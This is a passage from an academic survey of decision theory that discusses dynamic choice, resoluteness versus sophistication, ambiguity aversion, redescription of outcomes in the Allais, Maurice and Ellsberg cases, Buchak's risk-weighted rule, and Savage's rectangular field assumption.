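McClennen defends resoluteness because it can benefit the agent both earlier and later. He treats her as a series of selves, one at each choice, who can cooperate or get in each other's way. They need only some common interests, not a deep metaphysical unity. If each can see that they all do better when they coordinate, each has a reason to do her part.

If the device that would force Ruth to gamble costs $50, the sophisticated Ruth buys it, while the resolute Ruth gambles without it and has $50 more at every point. Both the earlier and the later Ruth gain from being resolute.

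Without the device, however, the interests of the earlier and later Ruth diverge. If the 25% chance comes up, the sophisticated Ruth has $3,000, while the resolute Ruth has a gamble that she would value at $2,800 if she looked only ahead. By this measure, the resolute plan is worse for the later Ruth, although it was better for the earlier one. McClennen's argument from mutual benefit therefore covers the cases in which an agent would otherwise pay to bind herself, but does not obviously apply to the simple tree.

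Critics also doubt that a plan gives you a reason to carry it out once making it has brought whatever benefit it can. They often cite a puzzle that the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that would make you ill for a day. You do not have to drink it to get the money. By the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking can only make you ill. Since you know this tonight, it seems that you cannot form the intention.

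The same doubt applies to Ruth's plan. It was worth adopting because it exchanged a 25% chance of $3,000 for a 20% chance of $4,000. Once the first draw has gone her way, neither lottery is available any longer, so it is unclear why that exchange should still give her a reason to gamble.

Etchart-Vincent finds an answer in work by George Ainslie and by Jean-Christophe Vergnaud on how people keep private rules. Someone who breaks a resolution once sets a precedent that makes it easier for her later selves to break the next one. Each time she keeps it, she becomes more confident that she can. This is a believable account of how people stay off drink, but it applies only if there will be a next time. It also means that Ruth's choice has a future consequence, its effect on her self-control. An agent who gambles for that reason can keep separability if she counts her self-control among the outcomes.

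### The sunk-cost objection

A man who sits through a dull film because he paid for the ticket is letting a cost he cannot recover decide how he spends his evening. Following Machina's rule can look like the same mistake. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein raised this objection in 2009, as part of a critique of theories that treat ambiguity aversion, the preference for bets with known odds over bets with unknown odds, as rational.

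An example from Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, shows where the objection applies. A company is testing a drug. An investor knows that the drug has a one in three chance of regular performance, but has no idea how the remaining two thirds divide between good and bad. She can choose between investments f₁ and g₁, or between f₂ and g₂, with these payoffs in millions of dollars:

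| Investment | Regular | Good | Bad | Lowest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.3 |
| g₁ | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.7 |
| f₂ | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |
| g₂ | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The last column uses a common rule for ambiguity aversion, under which she values each option by its lowest expected utility across all the probabilities she considers possible (here utility equals money). She prefers g₁ to f₁, and f₂ to g₂. The economist Daniel Ellsberg made this pattern famous in 1961 with an example about drawing balls from an urn. The pattern violates the sure-thing principle, because the two pairs differ only in what both options in a pair pay if the drug performs badly.

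Now suppose she learns before choosing that performance is not bad. Both pairs then offer the same choice between f, which pays if performance is regular, and g, which pays if it is good. If she sticks to her plans, she picks g in the first pair and f in the second. The two situations differ only in what a bad result would have paid, and she can no longer win or lose that money. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think she has no better reason to consider it than to consider the price of the film ticket.

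Marciano Siniscalchi replied in the same year, in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, that an ambiguity-averse agent need not behave like this, because she can keep separability and give up dynamic consistency. After the news, the chance of regular performance lies between one third and one, and the chance of good performance between zero and two thirds, so the rule favours f in both pairs. If she is sophisticated, she foresees this and plans for it, and the lost payoff plays no part in her later choice. She sometimes has to give up the plan she liked best, or turn down free information that would lead her away from it. Siniscalchi considers these the ordinary drawbacks of a conflict between what one wants earlier and what one wants later. Bradley and Stefánsson note his later remark that "information aversion" is a misleading name for turning down the information, since the agent avoids it only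 where it would defeat her purpose.

This defends ambiguity aversion but not Machina's rule. Hill denies that the investor faces a conflict. Dynamic consistency concerns plans, and people plan for the situations they expect to be in. When the investor in the example first chooses, she isn't told that the company will report only whether performance is bad. It might release the full results or say nothing. If she expects any of several reports, her original choice corresponds to several later ones. She may prefer f after one report and g after another, and whichever she prefers at first will agree with one of them. We can no longer infer that she has gone back on a plan.

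A critic might answer that we can tell her what the company will report. Hill then argues that if she expects only that report, and is dynamically consistent in his sense, her initial beliefs must have a special form that does not produce Ellsberg's pattern. So she cannot both see the critic's tree and have the preferences that cause the trouble. He also concludes that an ambiguity-averse agent turns down information only if it interferes with other information she was expecting, in which case it isn't really free.

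The proposal helps Ruth less. Hill develops it for cases in which the agent's beliefs leave the probabilities open. Ruth knows all the probabilities, when she will choose, and what she will have learned by then, so she has no other decision tree to appeal to.

### When the past leaves something behind

The mother seems right to refuse a second toss, and the man in the cinema seems wrong to stay, though both take account of the past. Bradley and Stefánsson offer a way to distinguish such cases. On their view, a chance of getting something can have value in itself. The mother gave Benjamin a fair chance, which benefited him even though he lost.

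They test the idea on a harder case. A decision maker can give a good to one person, or give up a small part of it to toss a coin for the rest between two others. She prefers the toss because it spreads the chances more evenly. But once the coin has landed, nobody has a half chance any more, and it looks better to give the whole good to the first person than a slightly smaller one to the winner. She seems bound to abandon her plan, and a sophisticated agent who foresaw this would not toss the coin.

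Bradley and Stefánsson answer that if she ignores the result of the coin toss, she takes back the chances she gave. This seems right, because the two people had chances only if she was going to follow the coin. She therefore has a reason, after the toss, to give the good to the winner, and can foresee that she will act on it. She is not being inconsistent, and she doesn't have to force herself to choose against her preferences. She violates separability if descriptions of outcomes include only who gets how much, but satisfies it if they also include what chances people had.

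Nothing comparable holds for the investor. She liked g₁ because it offered a known two-thirds chance of winning. After she learns that performance is not bad, g₁ offers an unknown chance between zero and two thirds, so her reason for choosing it is gone. Bradley and Stefánsson think it would be strange for her to stick to the plan. They recommend giving up reduction instead and treating a choice she will make after receiving news as different from one she makes without it, even if the payoffs match.

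They say the same about Allais's problem, and their reasoning implies that Machina is right about the mother but wrong about Ruth. If Ruth dislikes risk, or expects to regret passing up a sure gain, then a sure $3,000 is just as attractive after she has survived a first draw as it would be without one. She should plan from the start to take it, and then do so. She would then have no reason to pay for a device that forced her to gamble.

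### Do violators fail by their own standards?

Defenders of independence could reply that none of this matters if someone who violates independence predictably does badly by her own standards. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* argues that this charge conflates two ideas of what her own standards are. Either her attitudes to uncertain prospects are among her ultimate ends, or she values prospects only as means to outcomes.

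Suppose first that prospects belong among her ends. If the prospects that count are those open to her now, Ruth is right to take the $3,000 when she gets the choice. She then fails to bring about the lottery she preferred at the start, but that lottery is no longer one of her ends. If the original prospects count, as Machina holds, she is right to gamble, and nothing requires her to base her choice on what lies ahead. Each standard supports only one of the two requirements that Hammond needs. If both sets of prospects count, her ends conflict and she must find a compromise, but she need not change her preferences.

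This option also creates a problem for those who defend the violator. Someone with a strong enough desire for certainty could prefer a safe prospect that turns out worse in every state. If that desire is beyond criticism, we cannot call her irrational, so we must give up even the principle that one should not choose a prospect that is worse in every state.

Suppose instead that only outcomes count. Then the sophisticated Ruth who pays $50 for her device does make a mistake, because she could have gambled without it and been $50 richer however the draws went. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld objects that she could not have done so, since she knows that she would take the $3,000. But she would take it only because she insists on following her preference between the prospects open to her, and that preference has no special authority if only outcomes count. The paper compares her to a monster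 that wants only cookies and must choose between forty cookies and an even chance of a hundred. Its desire for cookies does not determine which it should choose, so it may choose either. Similarly, Ruth may gamble against her later preference without being irrational, and she then avoids the loss while still violating independence.

Much depends on whether caring only about outcomes settles the choice between forty cookies and the gamble. Someone who thinks that utility measures how strongly the monster wants each number of cookies, and that the monster should maximise its expected utility, will say that it does. But that person already accepts expected utility theory, and the argument from decision trees was supposed to give a reason to accept it.

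### What people do in trees

Machina's rule predicts that people will violate separability but keep their plans. In *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect* (1998), Robin Cubitt, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden tested the principles separately by changing one feature at a time in problems of the same type as Ruth's. People violate separability if they choose differently when a choice follows a chance event than when they face the same choice on its own. They violate dynamic consistency if they choose differently when they must commit before the chance event than when they may wait until after it. They violate reduction if their commitment in a two-stage problem differs from their choice between one-stage lotteries with the same final probabilities.

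According to Etchart-Vincent, this experiment and a later one by Jerome Busemeyer and colleagues found that people largely satisfied separability and systematically violated dynamic consistency. This is the opposite of what Machina's rule and McClennen's resoluteness predict. The result fits either a naive agent or a sophisticated one who cannot bind herself, since both take the $3,000 when they reach the choice. An experimenter would need something like McClennen's extra ticket to tell them apart.

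The finding is also hard to reconcile with Kahneman and Tversky's. Their respondents committed themselves before the first stage and still answered almost as people did in the straight choice. If people satisfy separability but not dynamic consistency, the two sets of answers should have differed. Those choices were hypothetical, which may matter. Etchart-Vincent warns that experiments on dynamic choice are few and difficult to interpret, and she does not think that such behaviour shows what a rational agent should do. She concludes that resoluteness is the better ideal, though sophistication better describes how people behave.

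### What the agent has to remember

An agent whose preferences satisfy separability can solve a tree by backward induction. She settles the last choices first, replaces each with its result, and works back to the start. If the tree has twenty choice points with two moves at each, she makes twenty comparisons. The same tree can contain up to 2²⁰ complete plans, over a million, and an agent who values only complete lotteries may have to compare them all. Etchart-Vincent describes some ways to reduce this work. Machina's rule lets the agent reassess the remaining options at each point, and other theorists have found conditions under which backward induction still works for part of the tree.

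All of these agents need a record of the past, and it is unclear how far back it should go. Ruth had run many risks before the 75% one. If a risk she has borne still counts, then in principle the risks she ran last week and last year count too, and her whole life up to now becomes part of the lottery. LaValle complained that a violator's tree would have to extend far into her future, and under Machina's rule it would have to extend into her past as well. Any analyst who starts the tree at a convenient point assumes separability for everything before it.

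An observer faces a similar problem. Suppose that he sees Ruth choosing between $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000, knows her function V, and knows that she follows Machina's rule. He still can't say what she will do until he knows what else might have happened. Let her value a 95% chance of a prize at 90% of it. Then her choice varies with the first stage as follows:

| First stage | Value of taking the $3,000 | Value of gambling | Ruth's choice |
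|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3,000 | $2,800 | $3,000 |
| 75% chance of nothing | $600 | $680 | Gamble |
| 75% chance of $3,000 | $3,000 | $2,870 | $3,000 |

She faces the same options in all three cases, and the last two differ only in what she would have received if the first draw had gone the other way.

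## Writing the extra concern into the outcome

Under Machina's rule, Ruth has to keep track of the risks she has run. Another approach is to include those risks in the description of the outcomes. If "nothing after turning down $3,000" is a separate outcome from "nothing", she can consider only what lies ahead and still take account of what she gave up. Philosophers call this redescription, or reindividuation of outcomes.

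### Splitting an outcome

Redescription takes four steps. For Allais's tickets, they go as follows:

1. Find the violated axiom. The common choices, A₁ over A₂ and A₄ over A₃, violate the sure-thing principle.
2. Name the feature the chooser cares about. Ticket 1 pays nothing under both A₁ and A₃, but only under A₃ has she given up a sure million.
3. Split the outcome. In that one case, replace "nothing" with "nothing after giving up a sure gain", and give it its own utility.
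4. Check the axiom again. A₁ and A₃ now differ on ticket 1 as well as on tickets 12–100, so the principle no longer applies to the two pairs.

The utilities used earlier were 0 for nothing, 10 for one million and 13 for five million. With these, any utility below −20 for the new outcome makes A₄ better than A₃ and leaves A₁ better than A₂.

Allais similarly thought that a 1% chance of nothing weighs more when it stands alone, as in A₃, than when it is added to an 89% chance of nothing, as in A₁. But as Baccelli and Mongin (2021) point out in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, he took this as a reason to reject the axiom. The observation alone does not settle whether to change the axiom or the outcomes. Baccelli and Mongin also quote Howard Raiffa's 1968 complaint about redescription, which is that it gains flexibility but zero is no longer the same as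 zero.

### Maurice's circle

The philosopher John Broome showed how high the price could be with an example about a man called Maurice. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains and stay in. (Turning them down for Rome strikes him as cultured, not cowardly.) Writing H, R and M for the three options, he has

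H ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H,

which violates transitivity.

The same four steps remove the circle. Staying at home is cowardly only when the alternative is mountaineering, so we split "home" in two. Let H(R) be staying at home when he could have gone to Rome, and H(M) staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering. His preferences are now

H(R) ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H(M),

with home at both ends of the ranking and no circle.

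But this works for any circle of preferences, whether or not the agent's reasons are good. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, imagines an investor, Herb, whose only aim is a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he has odd feelings about particular pairings. If we split "Fiat" into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", his preferences become transitive, just as Maurice's did. If we may split outcomes whenever we like, transitivity rules out no pattern of choices between pairs of options.

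Broome used this result against a view he called moderate Humeanism, after David Hume, who wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger. Moderate Humeans hold that no single preference is irrational on its own, and that only inconsistent combinations of preferences are. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, reconstructs the argument as a dilemma. If outcomes can be split without limit, the moderate view becomes the extreme view that any pattern of choice is rational. If there is a limit, some differences between outcomes cannot justify a preference, and anyone whose preference rests on such a difference is irrational whatever else she prefers.

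### Where to stop splitting

Broome accepted a limit on splitting outcomes. On his principle, an outcome is split in two if and only if the two versions differ in a way that could make it rational for someone to prefer one to the other. He also offered an alternative that he thought was equivalent, in which people may split outcomes freely but, to be rational, must be indifferent between outcomes that do not differ in such a way.

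Under either version, Herb remains irrational. If what Fiat is listed alongside is no reason to want its shares more or less, then either the two Fiats are one outcome or he must be indifferent between them. He violates transitivity in both cases. Maurice is rational if choosing home over the mountains really is cowardly, since cowardice makes staying at home worse. The Allais chooser is rational if having given up a sure gain is a good reason to mind getting nothing.

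The principle is harder to apply when the reason is less familiar than cowardice. In a variation by Filipović, Maurice has the same preferences but knows that if he stays at home he will watch a documentary about mountains. He would feel silly doing so just after turning down a real mountain. Feeling silly makes staying at home a different outcome if it is reasonable for him to mind it, but we wanted to use the principle to decide whether it is reasonable. We therefore need a separate theory of which concerns are reasonable, and the axioms do not supply one.

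Broome's principle can also be too generous. James Dreier pointed out that an outsider may be able to justify a set of preferences with a reason the agent never had in mind. Someone who prefers H to R, R to M and M to H because she has lost track of her own preferences has made a mistake, even if a fear of cowardice would have justified the same choices. Baccelli and Mongin therefore favour a principle that treats outcomes as different only if the agent actually prefers one to the other. They add that this is hard to check in complicated cases. We can ask Maurice about cowardice, but an Allais chooser may say only that she would have regretted the gamble, and we cannot tell from that how she divides up the outcomes.

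Johan Gustafsson proposes a similar principle to Broome's in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). He treats x and y as the same outcome if and only if reason requires indifference between getting x for certain and getting y for certain. The two principles usually give the same result. They differ if reason allows someone to find x and y impossible to compare but forbids her to prefer either, in which case Gustafsson counts two outcomes and Broome counts one. Applying Gustafsson's principle can also mean imagining getting an outcome for certain when nobody could, such as a million won against the odds.

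Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, rejects both limits. Suppose that reason requires indifference between two seats in an empty cinema, but a woman prefers the one on the left, picks it whenever she can and would pay for it. If the two seats count as one outcome, her utility function has to give them the same value, so the theory implies that she goes against her own utilities when she pays. But she is doing what anyone with her desires should do. Utilities have to be able to describe an irrational agent's real preferences before we can criticise those preferences, so Schwarz thinks we should say that the left-hand seat has more utility for her, that paying for it maximises her expected utility, and that her desire is unreasonable.

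This objection works against merging outcomes, but not against Broome's alternative. If the theory treats the two seats as different outcomes and requires her to be indifferent between them, it can describe her preference correctly and still count it as irrational. Schwarz would still object that this criticism doesn't belong in decision theory. He wants a general account of how an agent should pursue her goals given her information, whatever those goals are. He accepts that any behaviour then fits expected utility theory, since we can always imagine an agent whose only goal is to behave in that way.

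### Letting the agent's concerns decide

Mamou thinks Humeans can avoid Broome's dilemma because they never needed a justification for splitting outcomes. Savage already required a description to include everything relevant to the agent. Maurice always saw staying at home after refusing the mountains as a separate outcome, so an analyst who lists only three outcomes has described his problem wrongly. We should apply transitivity to the corrected list, and we may not change the list again just because his preferences violate it. In Mamou's view, a separate theory of how agents represent their choices should determine which description is correct.

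Dreier argued that even when outcomes are fully described, transitivity still constrains preferences about choices the agent can never face. Since Maurice prefers H(R) to R and R to M, transitivity requires him to prefer H(R) to M. He can never be offered that choice, because once mountaineering is available, staying at home is no longer H(R). But he can ask himself whether he would prefer a week at home with no hint of cowardice to a week in the mountains. If he would not, his preferences are intransitive even after the split.

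The test needs care, because people can have the same cyclic preferences for different reasons. Mamou describes Mauricette, who chooses mountaineering over home because she loves skiing, and Rome over mountaineering because she loves the city. She chooses home over Rome because being in Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. She would rather ski than stay at home, however she came to be at home, so she fails the test that Maurice passes, though her reasons seem as good as his. In her case, the outcome to split is Rome. We have to know what she cares about before we know which imaginary choice to ask her about.

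Filipović objects that neither Dreier nor Mamou can rule out Herb's preferences. Herb may have all the imaginary preferences that Dreier's test requires, and the company Fiat is listed with evidently matters to him, so Mamou must include it in the outcome. But Herb's feelings don't establish his aims. If he wants only a high return, as the example says, then the pairing does not matter to him in itself, and his feelings lead him to choose against his own aim. If he cares about pairings for their own sake, he is strange, but a Humean has no reason to call him irrational. So transitivity still rules out some preferences on the Humean view, but we need to know a person's aims as well as her choices to tell whether she has violated it.

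This makes it harder to defend transitivity by appeal to money pumps. In a money pump, an agent willingly pays for each of a series of trades and ends up with what she started with, but less money. Gustafsson uses such arguments to defend completeness, transitivity and independence. Money pumps work on Maurice even after the split. He starts with a mountaineering trip and pays a little to exchange it for Rome, then a little more to stay at home. When someone offers him mountaineering again, staying at home would be cowardly, so he pays a third time to go.

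Broome thought this unfair to Maurice, as if someone had stolen his shirt and sold it back to him. The new offer turns H(R), which Maurice had paid for, into H(M), which he dislikes. Filipović replies that the trader has used no trick and knows nothing that Maurice doesn't. Broome seems right that each offer changes what Maurice has. But then Herb can say the same about his Fiat shares, and we can no longer use the money pump to show that circular preferences are irrational. Filipović concludes that we should describe outcomes as things people can exchange, and accept that not everyone's preferences have to be transitive. If all three holidays are good enough, Maurice may reasonably take the first one he is offered.

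### Too much or too little left open

Lara Buchak changes the rule instead of the outcomes, and she argues that redescription cannot do the same job. Her risk-weighted rule, in a form equivalent to the one given earlier, replaces the probability of each outcome with the weight

r(probability of doing at least that well) − r(probability of doing better).

Suppose that r(p) = p². A coin toss for a utility of 100 or 0 is then worth 25, because r(½) = ¼. Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, also gives an example with three outcomes, which have utilities 3, 5 and 6 and probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Their weights are 1 − 0.49 = 0.51, 0.49 − 0.16 = 0.33 and 0.16. The lottery is worth

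0.51 · 3 + 0.33 · 5 + 0.16 · 6 = 4.14,

compared with an expected utility of 4.8.

A defender of expected utility could try to get 4.14 by attaching utility to pairs, each consisting of an outcome and the act that led to it. Winning 100 on a coin toss would then be a different outcome from receiving 100 as a gift. But each pair belongs to only one act, so if nothing limits the utilities of these pairs, we can choose any probabilities we like and then adjust the utilities until every act gets the right total. Someone who values a bet on heads at 25, and losing it at 0, might think heads has a probability of ½ and value winning at 50, or think it has a probability of ¼ and value winning at 100. We could no longer infer from her preferences what she believes or how much she wants anything.

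We could instead use a fixed rule to calculate the utility of each pair from the utility of its outcome. An obvious rule is to divide each outcome's weight by its probability, which gives factors of 1.7, 1.1 and 0.4, and to multiply its utility by the result. The new utilities are 5.1, 5.5 and 2.4, and

0.3 · 5.1 + 0.3 · 5.5 + 0.4 · 2.4 = 4.14.

Buchak found that this rule fails when outcomes are equally good. Suppose the middle outcome is two equally good prizes, with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1. The formula orders outcomes from worst to best, so we must put one prize first. If we put the likelier prize first, its factor is 1.2 and its new utility is 6. If we put it second, its factor is 1 and its new utility is 5. Since the prizes are equally good, we have no basis for choosing between these answers. The rule therefore cannot assign consistent utilities, which is why Buchak thinks a fixed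 rule leaves too little open.

### Pettigrew's repair

Richard Pettigrew removes the inconsistency in *Buchak on risk and rationality III* by treating equally good outcomes as a group. Let pⱼ be the probability of the j-th group, counting from the worst, and Pⱼ the probability of doing at least that well. The utility of getting outcome x from act f is then

u\*(x, f) = sⱼ · u(x), where sⱼ = (r(Pⱼ) − r(Pⱼ₊₁)) / pⱼ,

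and r(Pⱼ₊₁) is zero for the best group. Both middle prizes now have a factor of 1.1 and a utility of 5.5. Anyone whose preferences satisfy Buchak's axioms turns out to maximise expected utility over these pairs, with a single probability function, so the rule does not leave too much open either.

He thinks the factors make psychological sense. If a cautious agent ends up with the worst outcome, she knows she was sure of getting at least that much and had some chance of more. She therefore values it more than she would value the same thing received as a gift. If she gets the best outcome, she knows she was lucky and values it less.

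Pettigrew has a further reason for wanting an expected utility. He regards the value an agent gives an option as her estimate of the utility it will bring. Suppose she values a bet on heads and a bet on tails at 25 each, and each pays 100 if it wins and 0 if it loses. If the coin lands heads, the true values are 100 and 0, so her squared errors add up to 75² + 25² = 6,250. Estimates of 50 would have given a total of 5,000. The totals are the same if the coin lands tails, so her estimates of 25 are less accurate either way. Buchak accepts the arithmetic but points out that it concerns the agent's estimates as a whole. It does not show that she will ever choose an option that is worse than another however things turn out.

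Buchak also objected that decision theory is about choosing means to ends, whereas a pair combines an end with the means to it. Pettigrew replies with a case adapted from the philosopher Bernard Williams. If I do not shoot a prisoner, someone else will, and I would rather not be the one who shoots. I start with how bad his death is if I don't cause it, then count it as worse if I do. Similarly, a cautious agent can start with the value of £50 received for certain and adjust it for the risk in the act that produced it. On this view, the outcome received for certain is as close as we can get to a pure end.

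Buchak answers that the new utilities do not measure anything we can recognise in the agent. The zero point of a utility function is arbitrary, so we can subtract 3 or 5 from every original utility without changing what it says about her preferences. The new utilities in the three-outcome example then change as follows:

| Original utilities | Worst outcome | Middle outcome | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
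| 3, 5, 6 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| 0, 2, 3 | 0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| −2, 0, 1 | −3.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

The lottery's total falls by exactly 3 or 5, as every other lottery's does, so the agent's ranking of acts stays the same. But the ranking of the new outcomes changes from row to row. In the first row the worst outcome ranks above the best, in the second it ranks below the best, and in the third the best outcome also ranks above the middle one. If there is a fact about which of these outcomes she prefers, the numbers cannot represent it. Buchak thinks this happens because the numbers combine two attitudes that her theory separates, namely how much the agent wants an outcome and how much weight she gives to the better possibilities.

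How serious this is depends on what we want from redescription. Pettigrew's numbers reproduce the agent's choices among acts. But we split "home" because Maurice prefers staying in without cowardice to staying in with it. Pettigrew's split is not based on any such preference, so it lacks the reason that made Maurice's case persuasive.

### Testing the repairs

Baccelli and Mongin think people usually propose redescriptions without fully working them out, and that debates about who may split which outcome miss this more basic problem. They recommend developing each redescription with the existing tools of decision theory and checking whether it still both explains the choices and protects the axiom.

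The Allais case fails this test. If getting nothing under A₃ involves regret, so does getting a million under A₄ when tickets 2–11 would have paid five million under A₃. With −30 for regretful nothing, A₃ is worth 9.9. If each of those ten tickets takes more than one unit of utility from A₄, A₄ drops below 9.9 and the common choice disappears. To be consistent, we must also add regret to A₁ and A₂, since ticket 1 pays nothing under A₁ and a million under A₂. Regret that compares acts ticket by ticket is then the same in both pairs, because the acts in each pair differ only on tickets 1–11. It can favour the risky act in both pairs or the safe act in both, but it cannot produce Allais's pattern. (It can if each act depends on a separate draw.)

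Unlike regret, disappointment depends on what the same act might have paid on other tickets. In a formula from the decision theorist David Bell, an outcome loses utility according to how far it falls short of the act's average prize. The average is $0.5 million for A₁ and $1.39 million for A₃, so drawing nothing is a much bigger let-down under A₃. If shortfalls of up to $0.5 million hardly matter and one of $1.39 million lowers utility by 30 units, A₃ is again worth about 9.9, and expected utility favours A₁ and A₄. (Baccelli and Mongin instead rank acts by their worst outcome and report the same result, but that rule would favour A₂ over A₁, since drawing nothing is less of a let-down under A₂.) However, this explanation violates the sure-thing principle, because the value of ticket 1 now depends on what tickets 12–100 pay. Regret satisfies the principle but doesn't explain the choices.

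A defender can put the disappointment into the outcomes, so that the principle no longer applies. Baccelli and Mongin call this trivial. They want a principle of rationality to imply the second Allais choice, given the first, not merely leave it open. Schwarz instead wants a theory that allows for any goal, and he finds models designed for regret or risk alone too restrictive. He thinks the two sides disagree mostly because they use "utility" for different things. He grants that someone who wants to predict consumer behaviour may do better to define utility over goods and change the rule.

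The strategy does slightly better with the economist Amartya Sen's examples of choices that depend on the menu, such as a guest who never takes the largest slice of cake. The guest violates the condition that someone who chooses an option from a menu should still choose it when other options are removed. Existing theories of choice under social norms can accommodate the guest, but the condition holds only because it no longer applies to the choices that seemed to violate it.

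Of the three problems, this approach works best on Ellsberg's. His urn contains one red ball and two others, each either black or yellow. He thought someone could reasonably prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, and also a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". Suppose the red ball has the number 1 and the others have the numbers 2 and 3. The agent then knows neither which number will come up nor which of four ways the urn is coloured. Theories of second-order expected utility, which economists developed in the 2000s, first calculate a bet's expected utility for each colouring. They then apply a curved function to each result and average the transformed values.

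Let winning be worth 1 and losing 0, let all numbers and colourings be equally likely, and let the function be the square root. A bet on red has an expected utility of ⅓ under every colouring, so its final value is √⅓, or about 0.58. A bet on black has an expected utility of ⅔, ⅓, ⅓ or 0, depending on the colouring, and the average of the square roots is about 0.49. A bet on "black or yellow" has a final value of about 0.82 and a bet on "red or yellow" about 0.80, so the formula gives both of Ellsberg's preferences. The sure-thing principle holds for uncertainty about the number and about the colouring separately, but not for the two together. The description of the states and the rule for combining them have changed, but the outcomes are still just winning and losing.

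## The formal cost of richer outcomes

Redescription protects the axioms by adding to the list of possible outcomes. The theorems that derive utilities and probabilities from preferences assume that any outcome on this list could occur in any state, or with any probability. This assumption causes few problems when outcomes are sums of money, but when they include facts about the choice itself, such as what else was on offer, some of the combinations the theorems require are contradictory.

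### Acts that nobody could perform

Savage's theorem concerns an agent who has preferences over every act, and it counts any assignment of outcomes to states as an act. Suppose that someone will draw a card, which may be red or black, and that there are four outcomes:

- F: five million
- S: a million, received for certain
- N: nothing, with no sure gain on offer
- P: nothing, having passed up a sure gain

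Two states and four outcomes make sixteen acts. In the table, the row gives the outcome if the card is red, and the column gives the outcome if it is black.

| | F if black | S if black | N if black | P if black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F if red | possible | impossible | possible | possible |
| S if red | impossible | possible | impossible | impossible |
| N if red | possible | impossible | possible | impossible |
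| P if red | possible | impossible | impossible | possible |

A gamble that pays five million on black and nothing on red belongs in the bottom row if the agent could have had a sure million instead, and in the row above if she could not. No act leads to N on red and P on black, because she chooses before the draw and the colour of the card cannot affect whether a sure gain was on offer. Nor can she receive a million "for certain" only if the card is red. Eight of the sixteen acts are impossible, but the theorem requires her to rank them all.

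Broome called this requirement the rectangular field assumption, as Steele and Stefánsson note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*. The field of a preference relation is the set of things it ranks. Here the field contains every combination of an outcome on red with an outcome on black, so it forms a full rectangle. Deleting the impossible acts would leave holes in it.

Savage cannot just delete these acts, because he uses them to work out what the agent believes. He takes her to think one event at least as likely as another if she likes betting on it at least as much, where a bet gives the better of two outcomes if the event happens and the worse if it doesn't. One of his axioms requires her ranking of the events to be the same whichever two outcomes are used. With S and N, there are no such bets to compare. He also needs constant acts, which lead to the same outcome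 in every state, to compare outcomes. In *Context-Dependent Utilities*, Gaifman and Liu call the assumption that constant acts exist highly problematic and point out that it is missing from his list of postulates. Lotteries with known odds raise the same difficulty, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers every mixture of outcomes, including a 50% chance of the outcome "a million received for certain".

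Impossible acts also arise when the Allais outcomes are redescribed. The sure-thing principle still applies to the agent, but it requires her to have a preference about an act that makes no sense. With a utility of −30 for P, A₄ has an expected utility of 10 and A₃ has 9.9. Replacing the million that both acts pay on tickets 12–100 with plain nothing (N) turns A₄ into A₂, and turns A₃ into a new act that leads to P on ticket 1, five million on tickets 2–11 and N on the rest. By the sure-thing principle, the agent must prefer A₂ to this new act, and the expected utilities agree, at 1.1 to 1.0. But the new act is impossible, because a sure gain would have to be on offer if she draws ticket 1 and not on offer if she draws ticket 50.

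Steele and Stefánsson see this as a tension within Savage's theory. Another of his axioms says that the value of an outcome must not depend on the state in which it occurs. Lemonade is better on a hot day, so the axiom is plausible only if we replace "lemonade" with "lemonade in hot weather". But the theory then requires an act that leads to lemonade in hot weather if the weather is cold. Adding detail to outcomes makes the axioms more reasonable, but it also makes it less reasonable to expect preferences over every act.

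Dreier has argued that the problem is not very important. Other theorists have tried to weaken the assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* mention two results like Savage's. Richard Bradley obtained one by adding structure to the set of prospects, and Gaifman and Liu obtained the other while assuming only two constant acts. Assuming so few constant acts makes the theorem much less demanding, but does not by itself eliminate mixed acts, such as N on red and P on black.

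### Preferences that no choice can reveal

Maurice's preferences among home, Rome and mountaineering stopped going in a circle once we split "home" in two. If we split all three holidays by which alternative he turned down, we get six outcomes, which make fifteen pairs. Maurice can face only three of these pairs: home or Rome, Rome or the mountains, and home or the mountains. No choice can show whether he would rather be at home having turned down Rome or at home having turned down the mountains, because no menu contains both.

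His three choices share no outcomes, so transitivity can constrain him only through the other twelve pairs of outcomes. This is why Dreier's test used an imaginary choice.

How much this matters depends on what a preference is. Many economists treat preferences as a summary of how someone chooses or would choose. Steele and Stefánsson observe that completeness then holds automatically, since people always have to choose something. But Maurice never has to choose within the twelve pairs, so on this view he has no preferences there, and the theory is wrong to assume that he does. Most philosophers regard a preference as a judgement that explains choices. Maurice may then judge which stay at home is better and tell us, but we cannot check his answer against his conduct.

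Maurice may also have no view. Most decision theorists follow the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that it be possible to complete a person's preferences without breaking the other rules. Maurice meets this requirement, because choices that share no outcomes always fit into one ranking. Under this weaker requirement we don't have to invent preferences for him, but it doesn't restrict what he does.

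### Measuring utility and predicting choices

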